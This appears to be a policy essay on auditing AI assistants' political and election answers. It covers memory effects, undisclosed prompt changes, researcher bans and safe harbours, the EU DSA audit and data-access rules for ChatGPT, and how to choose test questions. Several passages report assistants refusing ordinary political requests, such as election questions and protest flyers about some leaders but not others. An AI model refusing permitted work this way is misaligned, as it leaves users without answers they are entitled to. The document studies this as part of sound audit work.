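A new account has no history, so it can't show what an assistant tells someone who has used it for a year. The Algorithms+Elections Project avoided this problem by borrowing the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users before the midterms. Two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated all four answers to a question together, in random order and without labels showing which two had used memory. If both judges had the same political bias, it would affect all four ratings and mostly cancel out when the answers that used memory were compared with those that didn't.

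The Princeton team attributes a change in slant of 0.12 standard deviations to memory, counting changes in either direction. One standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread, is a little under one point on the seven-point scale here. The shift towards the user's own party was 0.10 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would move an answer from the middle of the ranking to about the 54th percentile, which few people would notice even with the two answers side by side.

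Such a shift could still matter because answers to Democrats moved towards the Democrats and answers to Republicans moved towards the Republicans. An audit that reports one score averaged over all users would miss this difference and could find no slant, even though the two groups read different accounts of the same race. The effect was also strongest for questions about news, which people may ask every week. But nobody has yet shown that a shift of a tenth of a point changes anyone's mind.

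A shift towards the user's party doesn't always make an answer more partisan. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs got an answer that leaned Democratic (−1.5) with memory off and a neutral one with memory on.

Of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice, two were outright endorsements, both given with memory on. If endorsements were equally likely with memory on or off, there would be a one in four chance of both coming with memory on, so this is weak evidence that memory causes them. But the same audit run only with memory off would have missed both.

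A larger budget would only partly remove this method's limits. People who let researchers install software in their browser may differ from those who refuse, and the volunteers came from only five states. The passages that volunteers hid or a program removed as sensitive may be the most personal ones, so the study may understate the effect of memory. Recruiting a new panel every month would be expensive. An auditor could use automated accounts for regular measurements and a panel once or twice a year to check how much the answers real users get differ from those the accounts get.

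### Records that only the company holds

Outside questioning can show that answers changed, but rarely why. In late October 2025, Grok 4 on the web scored the ethnonationalist claim in Scarso and colleagues' study anywhere from 10 to 92. Less than two weeks later, it scored the claim between 70 and 75, while the average through the API stayed at about 25. In the meantime, Elon Musk had shared a post citing sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts, but xAI published no documentation of the update. Stanusch and colleagues discovered a similar change by chance. When they went back to Copilot after three months, it was blocking about 30% of election questions in English, down from 90%.

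With dated change records, an auditor could match such jumps to particular decisions. The auditor could also check the records fairly easily by repeatedly asking a fixed set of questions. If the answers jump on a day with no entry, either the records are incomplete or something outside the company's control changed, such as the web pages the assistant found. System prompts are useful for the same purpose, and Anthropic began publishing those for its Claude apps in 2024. But Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests that knowing the prompt isn't enough for an outsider to reproduce the app.

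Auditors could use logs of real conversations to answer questions that are hard to answer with surveys, such as how many people ask about elections. Companies can already analyse their logs by topic. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. OpenAI based that figure on its own analysis of conversations with identifying details removed. The company could presumably produce a similar figure for elections, along with the share of those users who got a refusal.

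Privacy is the best reason to keep logs closed. People tell assistants about their illnesses, their debts and other people who never consented, and removing names is not enough to protect them. When AOL released search records without names in 2006, reporters identified one user from her searches. It would be safer for the company to run the auditor's scoring program on its own computers and hand over only totals. The auditor would have to trust the company to run the program honestly, but could test this by holding some conversations with unusual phrases beforehand and checking that the totals included them. EU law gives some researchers a right to platform data, but elsewhere this kind of access mostly depends on whether the company agrees.

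Companies are most protective of the model itself. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks of outside access, including theft of the model, stolen login details and evaluators who keep their access after the work ends. These risks are serious if an evaluator can copy a model that was very expensive to train. They are much less serious for a system prompt a few pages long or a list of dates on which filters changed. Parts of a prompt might help people get around safeguards, but a company could black out those lines and still show an auditor its instructions about politics.

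### Terms of service, bans and lawsuits

Companies expect software to use the API, and their terms often forbid automated use of the app. OpenAI's *Education terms*, like its general terms, bar users from extracting output "automatically or programmatically" and from getting around rate limits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such rules may restrict their method even for research. Princeton's browser extension may have the same problem, because volunteers who lend their accounts are still bound by the terms they accepted.

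Davidson and colleagues compared the November 2025 terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and found many rules that researchers could break without knowing it. OpenAI prohibits profiling people or inferring sensitive attributes, so a team that used one of its models to guess volunteers' politics from their chats might break that rule. The Princeton team asked its volunteers about their politics in a survey instead. Google's rules are spread over several documents, so it can be hard to tell which ones apply to Gemini. The terms also change, so a method allowed at the start of a two-year project may not be allowed by the end.

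The most likely penalty is the loss of an account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI companies have suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. It adds that many researchers wait to see what happens to others before they start, or choose less sensitive topics. A ban would particularly harm monitoring, because a three-month gap in a series of measurements can't be filled in later.

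The Princeton study has a close precedent in social media. Researchers at New York University had volunteers install a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements they saw on Facebook. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts and said it did so to protect users' privacy, partly to comply with an FTC order. The FTC replied that its order did not prevent good-faith research in the public interest.

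In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had reported on hate speech on the platform, partly for collecting data in breach of X's terms. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that it was about punishing the group for its speech. AI companies don't seem to have sued anyone over an audit of political answers, but a university's lawyers may still advise against such an audit because of the risk of a lawsuit.

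Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue that courts have compelling reasons not to enforce many of the restrictions in AI companies' terms, partly because these restrictions discourage good-faith research. However, a company can close an account without going to court, so a researcher may be legally in the right and still lose access.

Researchers' protection under criminal and copyright law is also incomplete. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that the US Justice Department said in 2022 it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research, but a lawyer at HackerOne, which connects firms with security testers, says this doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. According to Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the US Copyright Office considers several common ways of testing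 AI to fall outside the ban on breaking digital locks, but it did not create an exemption, so researchers who use other techniques may still be liable.

### The case for safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies for two safe harbours, which are promises not to punish people who follow certain rules. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical one, it would not suspend these researchers' accounts, or would at least give reasons and hear appeals. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. Many of them do this kind of research and would benefit from the protection, but so would anyone who wants to check a company's claims.

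Companies can point to the access programmes they already run for researchers. According to CyberScoop, for example, OpenAI selects outside testers through an application process and commissions their work. Longpre and colleagues object that admission can depend on knowing people at the company, and that companies may favour researchers who share their values. This objection is even stronger for political audits, because a company could admit only researchers whose politics suit it.

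HackerOne introduced a voluntary safe harbour for AI research on January 20, 2026. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith research as authorised and to support researchers if a third party takes legal action, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* also grants limited exemptions from the terms of service. But it binds only companies that sign up, and it covers research reported to the company while its programme is active, which suits a security flaw better than a year of measurements intended for the public.

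The main objection is that people with bad intentions would claim to be researchers. Henderson and Lemley sympathize with researchers but accept that companies would have fewer tools against misuse if courts refused to enforce their terms. They propose that legislation separate good uses from bad ones. AI Snake Oil's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, which supports the voluntary version, replies that researchers would be protected only if they had obeyed the law and the reporting rules, and that the company could judge afterwards whether they had.

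This worry applies much less to audits of default answers. A safety tester may need to get a model to explain how to make a weapon, and that request looks the same whether the tester is honest or not. An auditor of political answers asks when the polls close or what the candidates think about tariffs, as millions of other people do. The terms of service that hinder these audits are mostly those against automation. Companies also have a reasonable interest in these terms, because bots can overload a service or copy its output to train a rival model. A cap on the number of queries would address both problems. Even 12,000 queries over ten days would add very little to the billions that ChatGPT receives every day.

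Companies may also want to see results before the public does. Under its policy on security flaws, Anthropic asks researchers to coordinate the timing of disclosure so that it can fix a flaw before attackers learn about it. That reason doesn't apply to a slanted answer, which gives attackers nothing to exploit. Auditors arguably should report a wrong polling date to the company immediately, so that it can correct the answer before people vote, but they can do so without delaying publication.

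Safe harbours can also distort an audit. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could vouch for researchers' accounts, but a company that knows which accounts belong to auditors can give them better answers than other users get, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an emissions test. A safe harbour avoids this problem if it lets auditors identify their accounts only after they have finished collecting data. Until then, they could use ordinary accounts, stay below a published limit and keep records of every query. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum to companies' terms, which could include this protection.

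## The EU's audit and data access rules for ChatGPT

Auditors and researchers in the European Union will soon depend less on OpenAI's goodwill. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms and search engines. The designation requires OpenAI to assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses to society, pay for an annual audit, and give researchers data. OpenAI's risk assessment must cover elections and civic discourse, but the DSA doesn't require anyone to score political answers.

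### The designation

The DSA's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports the figure OpenAI declared for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a newer average of 185.6 million for the six months to September 30, 2026. OpenAI counts only people who use ChatGPT's search features, so ChatGPT's total number of European users is probably higher. Companies supply these figures themselves, and the Commission publishes them without vouching for the method.

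The new duties start in January 2027, although press reports gave earlier dates. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gave the end of November, and PPC Land gave the end of December. The European Commission's press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, sets the deadline at four months after notification, "i.e. by January 2027". PPC Land also found an error about Reddit's regulator that no longer appears in the release, so the Commission seems to have corrected an early version. The law firm Pinsent Masons also gives January in *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

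A service that composes answers is less obviously a search engine. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (Mast, 2026) calls the Commission's decision defensible because of the words "in any format", and adds that many people use ChatGPT as a search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that OpenAI has treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines in its transparency reports since 2024.

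The harder part of the definition to apply is "intermediary", because intermediaries carry, store or point to other people's content, whereas ChatGPT writes its own text. The law professor Joan Barata, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, thought ChatGPT fitted none of the DSA's three main categories of intermediary. Mast accepts that some of the rules fit badly for this reason. The Commission dealt with the problem by calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web to answer queries, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI did not contest that description, according to Olaizola Rosenblat's *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (2026).

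ChatGPT is the first AI assistant that the Commission has designated in its own right. Mast expects other chatbots with similar search functions to follow once they pass the threshold. Until then, the DSA's strictest rules apply to other assistants mainly when a company has built them into a designated service. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened an investigation into Grok, which is built into X.

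### Answers written without a web search

ChatGPT automatically searches the web for some questions and not others. A voter in Munich who asks for the date of the next federal election may get an answer based on current web pages, while one who asks whether a wealth tax is fair may get an answer from the model alone. If the DSA covers only answers that use search, it would apply to much of the factual material but not to many of the answers an auditor would check for slant.

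There are good arguments for the narrow reading. Under Recital 15 of the Digital Services Act, if the law covers only some of a company's services, its rules apply only to those. The Commission drew such a line in 2023, when it designated Snapchat as a social network. An official explained that it had not taken the messaging service into account, according to Agence Europe's *DSA, European Commission adopts its first set of designations*. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers quiz commission over ChatGPT designation under platform rulebook*, reports that a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament asked whether search and conversation were one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps.

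The broad reading relies on Article 34, which makes a company assess risks from its service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is a related system of ChatGPT's search, and observe that the designation doesn't appear to separate the two. The Commission's press release also supports this reading. In it, the Commission claims investigative powers over the functions behind the service and "where applicable, any related system". The words "where applicable" leave the Commission room to decide later.

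I find the broad reading more convincing because the comparison with Snapchat is weak. Snapchat users know whether they are posting publicly or writing to a friend, but ChatGPT users type into the same box whether or not the answer will use search, and the same product writes both kinds of answer. Even on the narrow reading, OpenAI would have to examine the model's training and system prompt insofar as they affect answers that use search. But a slant that appeared only in answers without search might still go unexamined, and it could take a court case to decide which reading is correct. Auditors can prepare for either outcome by recording whether each answer used search and reporting the two groups separately.

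### Who must do what, and by when

The dates in this table assume that OpenAI's duties begin at the start of January 2027.

| DSA article | Who acts | What they must do or may demand | First result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34, risk assessment | OpenAI | Identify and analyse the risks; keep the supporting documents for three years | January 2027, then yearly |
| 35, mitigation | OpenAI | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | January 2027 |
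| 37, audit | An auditor that OpenAI hires | Demand data, documents, test environments, and access to staff and premises | Report by about January 2028; publication by about April 2028 |
| 40(4), internal data | Vetted researchers, through a national regulator | Request data needed to study risks in the EU | Decisions from about spring 2027 |
| 40(12), public data | Researchers, directly from OpenAI | Request data that anyone can see in the interface | From January 2027, "without undue delay" |

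The Commission shares supervision of these rules with Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin. Both can require OpenAI to provide data to check its compliance and to explain how its algorithms work. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### Risk assessment and mitigation

Article 34 groups the risks into four categories: illegal content; fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and media pluralism; civic discourse, elections and public security; and public health, children, gender-based violence, and people's physical and mental well-being. OpenAI must consider how its algorithm design, terms, data practices and advertising affect each risk, taking account of differences between regions and languages.

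For elections, a serious assessment would test whether ChatGPT gives correct voting rules in all 24 official EU languages and treats political parties alike. For media pluralism, Vermeulen and Lemoine want OpenAI to examine which publishers ChatGPT cites and how that affects their visibility. But the DSA doesn't specify which questions to test or what result would count as a risk. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that a slight slant has no "foreseeable negative effect" on civic discourse, because nobody has shown how such a slant affects voters over time.

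OpenAI must also assess these risks before it introduces any function likely to have a critical impact on them. Turning memory on by default for all European users might qualify, as might a new default model. OpenAI decides whether a change qualifies and the auditor reviews that decision later, so a change could reach users long before anyone outside the company questions whether it needed an assessment.

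Article 35 then requires OpenAI to reduce the risks it has found, for example by changing the design of the service, testing its algorithms or adjusting its terms. The Commission can publish guidelines on how to do this, and in 2024 it published guidelines on elections. It recommended that companies base AI-generated election information on reliable sources, such as electoral authorities, as far as possible, and warn users about possible errors. These recommendations are closer to a checkable standard than anything in Article 34, because an auditor can count how often ChatGPT cites an electoral authority when someone asks how to vote by post.

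Slant is more delicate, because a company might make its answers about the EU slightly more favorable to avoid a fine. Under Article 35, companies must pay particular attention to how their measures affect fundamental rights. This should discourage crude censorship, but companies would still have an incentive to please the regulator.

### How the annual audit works

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). OpenAI chooses and pays its auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in financial auditing. To limit this conflict, the DSA bars auditors that have sold OpenAI other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and the auditor must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it. The auditor may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not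 depend on the result.

OpenAI first gives the auditor a description of its internal controls, the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and an explanation of its algorithms. The auditor then analyses the risk that ChatGPT breaks the rules, the risk that OpenAI's controls miss the breach, and the risk that the auditor misses it too. The auditor uses this analysis to set the criteria for each duty and a materiality threshold.

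The auditor must test OpenAI's internal controls and analyse whether the company has met each duty. It has to test the algorithms themselves only if it has reasonable doubts or considers a test necessary. An auditor with no doubts could therefore complete the audit without asking ChatGPT any questions about politics. If the auditor takes a sample, OpenAI may not interfere with it. The sample must be representative, and the auditor must take account of changes to the service during the year, personalisation, and concerns about minorities or vulnerable groups where they are relevant. A sample of English answers from one new account would be hard to defend under these rules.

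Reasonable doubts can come from outside the company. The rules mention guidance from the Commission and reports by the board of national regulators, but allow other sources, and the auditor may use published work by vetted researchers. If a university had shown that ChatGPT gave wrong postal voting deadlines in Bulgarian, the official auditor would find it hard to justify not running its own test. Independent audits could therefore influence the compulsory audit without having a formal role in it.

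The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the company's legal duties negative. If the auditor cannot reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance, it must explain why. Unless the result is wholly positive, OpenAI has one month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.

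OpenAI must publish the audit report, its risk assessment and its mitigation measures within three months of receiving the report, but may remove confidential information. OpenAI must finish its first risk assessment before the French presidential election in April 2027, but voters may not be able to read it until about a year after the vote.

### What earlier audits showed

The Commission designated the first 19 services (17 platforms and two search engines) in April 2023, and their first audit reports became public in late 2024. Most of the companies hired large accounting or consulting firms. EY audited Meta and Google, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, chose Holistic AI, which specialises in testing AI.

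Several of these audits ended in a negative overall opinion, which is mildly encouraging because it shows that auditors were willing to report breaches by companies that paid them. But the number of negative opinions is a poor measure of how serious the breaches were, because a company that falls short on one minor reporting duty gets the same overall opinion as one that fails on most of its duties. Readers have to read the separate conclusions to distinguish these cases.

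One weakness is that auditors base their criteria on the company's own benchmarks. An auditor may criticise a benchmark, but under the rules this only changes a positive conclusion to "positive with comments". If OpenAI used its own 500-question test as its benchmark for political bias, the auditor would probably start with that test, and might check whether OpenAI had run it properly without asking whether it was a good test.

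Auditors have also avoided some of the most contested questions by giving no conclusion, in some reports, on duties that the Commission was already investigating. They may have had sound legal reasons, but the public learned little from those reports about the issues that most concerned the regulator.

The Commission has been more effective when it tested a service itself. In July 2025, it announced preliminary findings that the shopping platform Temu had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products. Its evidence included a mystery shopping exercise in which buyers found unsafe toys and electronics. The Commission also criticised Temu for relying on general information about the industry. Temu's first audit report wasn't due until that autumn. The Commission fined Temu €200 million in May 2026, about two years after designating it.

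The same method would work well for ChatGPT. Officials could ask it election questions from ordinary accounts in several languages and compare the results with OpenAI's risk assessment. But if the Commission took two years to reach a decision, OpenAI might have replaced the model several times by then.

### Data for researchers

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. Under Article 40(4), researchers apply to the regulator in their own country or in Ireland for access to internal data. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, which can be a non-profit, and be independent of commercial interests. They must also disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, explain why they need it, and promise to publish their results free of charge. A second delegated regulation, in force since October 2025, gives the Irish regulator 80 working days to decide. A researcher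 who applied in the first week of January 2027 could expect a decision around the end of April.

If the regulator approves a researcher's application, it sends OpenAI a formal request. OpenAI then has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would create serious risks to security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative, such as letting the researcher work on OpenAI's own computers. The regulator makes the final decision, so access doesn't depend on OpenAI's consent.

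The delegated regulation gives examples of data that researchers may request, including records of what individual users saw, data on content moderation, and the results of tests that companies run before they introduce a feature. These test results could be very valuable for auditing default answers. If OpenAI had compared two system prompts on European users and found that one produced more refusals to answer questions about elections, a vetted researcher could ask for the results. The research must concern risks in the EU, so researchers cannot use Article 40 to study what ChatGPT told voters in Texas.

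Article 40(12) lets researchers ask the company for data that is already publicly accessible in its interface, without a regulator vetting them first. Vermeulen and Lemoine think this gives researchers a right to whatever is public on ChatGPT, but it is unclear whether default answers count as public. Anyone can get one by asking, but each answer appears in a private conversation. If the Commission decided that default answers count as public data, OpenAI would have trouble enforcing its ban on automated collection against researchers who met the DSA's conditions.

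The Commission has already challenged platforms over researchers' access to public data. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access, partly through terms of service that forbade them to collect the data themselves.

### AlgorithmWatch's request to Google

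The nearest precedent for a request about AI answers is an application by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin. At the end of October 2025, in the first week of the new rules, it requested internal data on AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the group wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the summary. The group argues that reliable reporting may no longer pay for itself if readers stop visiting news sites.

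AlgorithmWatch sent the application to the German regulator, which checks whether it meets the requirements. The group had also asked for data on chatbots in February 2024, ahead of that year's European elections, but the rules it needed were not in place until 20 months later.

AlgorithmWatch had also tested the summaries from outside. Google said it would not show them for news or politics, but in September 2025 AlgorithmWatch easily got several, including some that named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor months after he had left office. Political summaries then became rarer. By then AlgorithmWatch had joined a complaint to the regulator, but it says it can't tell whether the complaint caused the change. Finding the error took only a browser, but the test couldn't show how many people had seen it, which only Google knew.

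It is hard to say how well the request worked. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was already using its access as a vetted researcher, but it seems not to have published any findings. Other early applicants in Germany had little success. According to PPC Land, researchers withdrew six of the eight applications that the regulator there received by the end of 2025. If a company refuses access on grounds such as commercial secrecy, regulators can mediate, according to the AlgorithmWatch press release, which could add delay.

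A complaint may also get the Commission's attention. Reuters' *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026) reports that in April 2026, after newspaper publishers complained, the regulator asked the Commission to examine AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode. Google Search was already a designated search engine, so these cases avoid the dispute over whether a chatbot's answer counts as search. An applicant making a request to OpenAI might first have to settle that point, and a careful applicant would begin with answers that cite web pages.

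### What the AI Act's code of practice adds

The EU also regulates the models behind assistants through the AI Act. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under the safety and security chapter, a company that releases one of the most capable models sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

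The report must provide the system prompt and the company's model spec, including the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. The requirement covers Claude and Gemini as well as ChatGPT, and officials could compare each company's stated intentions with its assistant's behavior. However, the code mainly addresses dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also covers large-scale manipulation, but probably not an ordinary slant.

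Outside auditors don't receive these reports, and the code only requires companies to publish summaries where necessary. An auditor who wants to check whether an assistant follows its model spec must still rely on the version the company chooses to publish.

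## Choosing the questions

The EU's rules leave the choice of questions to the auditor, and that choice can decide the result. In Kevin Greene's tests, more than nine in ten answers about voting procedures were mostly accurate. Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Much of the gap probably comes from what the two teams asked, though they may also have scored answers differently. Official pages give registration deadlines, which an assistant can copy, but they don't list what candidates have promised on housing.

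### Voting advice and election facts

Before the Dutch general election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat for voting advice. The authority gave the chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, *Fact check*, 2025). It compared their advice with that of two established voting aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, which match a voter's views on 30 questions with the parties' positions.

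The chatbots recommended either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so more than 80% of the time, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025). Every party had the same number of profiles, so a chatbot that matched voters to parties correctly would have named these two no more often than any other pair. The two went on to win 46 of the 150 seats, or 31%, so their popularity doesn't explain the result either. The chatbots almost never suggested the Christian Democrats, who won 18 seats, even to voters whose views matched that party's.

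The authority could check the answers against the profiles, which is rarely possible for a question as political as whom to vote for. But supporters of tiny parties counted as much as supporters of large ones, so 56% is not the share of real voters who would get this advice. Most Dutch people say they wouldn't ask an AI for voting advice. The University of Amsterdam (2025) reports that 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 were likely to do so, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

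In October 2026, the Washington Post tested chatbots on facts about elections instead. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the newspaper gave six chatbots addresses in every US county and asked for a guide to the races and candidates. Of more than 3,000 guides, 48% did not say which congressional district the address was in, although every voter had a House race. Of the rest, 22% named the wrong district, so about 41% of all the guides got it right. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ were wrong for more than one address in five. ChatGPT was wrong less often, but mainly because it usually named no district. An auditor who counted only false statements would have given ChatGPT a better score for leaving out information the voter needed.

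Because the reporters covered every county, they couldn't pick convenient places. They also found errors that few people would have thought to look for, such as a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri. In Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT repeated a wrong district from a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. However, counting by county gives Loving County, Texas, with fewer than 100 residents, the same weight as Los Angeles County, with nearly 10 million. The error rate for the average voter could well be higher, because large counties contain several districts, which makes them easier to get wrong.

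### News and its sources

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* with the BBC in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity a common set of 30 news questions, plus some local ones. They worked in 14 languages and judged about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing faults in 31%, and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. Some questions were simple, such as "Who is the Pope?", which several assistants answered with "Francis" weeks after Leo XIV had succeeded him.

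Using the same questions let the EBU compare assistants across countries. But the journalists asked the assistants to use reporting from the journalists' own organisations where possible. Few ordinary users would do this, and it gave the assistants an extra way to fail on sourcing. Public broadcasters also have a stake in the finding because they compete with assistants for audiences.

NewsGuard designed its September 2026 audit to test whether chatbots cite partisan sites that look like local newspapers. It chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites of this kind, gave seven chatbots election prompts involving them, and collected 24 answers from each chatbot. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited such a site, and only one called a cited site partisan, according to Novaknown. In 7.7% of all answers, such a site was the only source named in the text. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of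 answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often during the period.

NewsGuard's 48.2% has little in common with the EBU's 45%, despite their similar size. NewsGuard's figure measures how often chatbots cite these sites when somebody asks about a subject the sites cover, and is weak evidence of how often election answers in general cite them. The ranking of chatbots is also uncertain. ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 17 of its 24 answers and Grok in 7. With so few answers, ChatGPT's true rate on questions like these could be anywhere from about 51% to 85%. An auditor can use common questions to estimate how often assistants fail and targeted ones to check a known weakness, but should report the results separately.

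### Criticism of rulers

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its content decisions, tested ten models for censorship by changing only the target named in each request. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) used seven requests in English, including a protest flyer, a satirical limerick and a yes-or-no opinion on whether a leader had done a good job. The researchers repeated each request for four targets, such as the king or the ruling party, in each of ten places. Five of these places actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The researchers tried each version five times and collected 13,524 answers.

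The models refused to write 14% of the flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against Charles III, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. When it refused to write a flyer against Turkey's president, it wrote that it would do the same for any political figure, "regardless of country". Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests.

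By requesting protest flyers about different heads of state, an auditor can detect unequal treatment without having to decide whether an assistant should write such flyers at all. If the assistant writes them about one head of state but not another, the auditor can ask why. The same method would work for senators or party leaders within one country.

Taiwan's result doesn't fit well with the idea that the models reflect local law. Taiwan protects free speech well, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. The model may have been reacting to Taiwan's dispute with China. The Oversight Board says it cannot determine the causes, and five places of each kind are too few to separate the possible ones. Its researchers also used the API with the hosting companies' safety filters switched off, so they tested the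 models rather than the assistants' default answers.

### Rights, identity and historical memory

Swapping names works less well for subjects specific to one country, such as India's caste system or Argentina's military dictatorship. In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) relied on experts instead. They chose 30 topics in 15 countries and put short, neutral questions to the free versions of eight chatbots, in English and in local languages. For each topic, one set of experts prepared a reference paragraph. A second set scored the chatbots' paragraphs from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factuality, balance and tone, using the reference paragraph for orientation.

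The chatbots generally wrote in a neutral style, but their answers had gaps that a yes-or-no question would not have revealed. Neutrality scores mostly averaged between 3.75 and 4.69, while balance averaged 3.50 in France and India and 3.38 in Peru. Answers about French secularism often omitted the 2004 law on religious symbols in schools and the 2010 ban on face coverings. Answers about Romania's health system mentioned staff shortages but largely left out the hospital fires and corruption cases that explain why many Romanians distrust it.

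The comparisons between countries are less convincing. The topics differed, and presumably so did many of the experts, so Peru may have had a harder subject or a stricter judge than Spain. The differences between subjects are also small, with social policy scoring about 4.13 overall and historical memory and corruption about 3.98.

### Who chooses the subjects

Dragomir and colleagues picked topics for their political sensitivity, but the wording of at least one is already slanted. One of their Indonesian topics is "Jokowi clinging to power", about the former president Joko Widodo. His supporters would describe the same events differently, and a question based on that title could easily be slanted in the same way.

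An auditor can give up some of this discretion by using somebody else's list. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025), a study of which news outlets models cite, took about half of its 24 topics from ProCon.org, an American site that sets out arguments on controversial issues. The researchers added current events such as Poland's presidential election, and named each topic after its Wikipedia article to keep the wording neutral. This protects them from accusations of choosing topics to suit themselves, but leaves much of the choice to the editors of two websites.

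Auditors could borrow a method from voting aids. For Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, young voters and experts draft statements about current issues, and the parties then supply their positions. An auditor could ask every party in parliament to nominate issues, add the ones that voters name in polls, and draw the final list by public lottery. A party might nominate only issues that embarrass its rivals, but the others could do the same, and the voters' issues would reduce the effect.

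Data on real use can help an auditor decide how many questions of each type to include. Nagler's and Pew's data suggest that people mostly ask assistants for political facts, so most of the questions should be factual. But the set should also include some rare requests, such as one for a flyer against the king of Thailand, because a refusal matters to the few people who make them.

### How people word their questions

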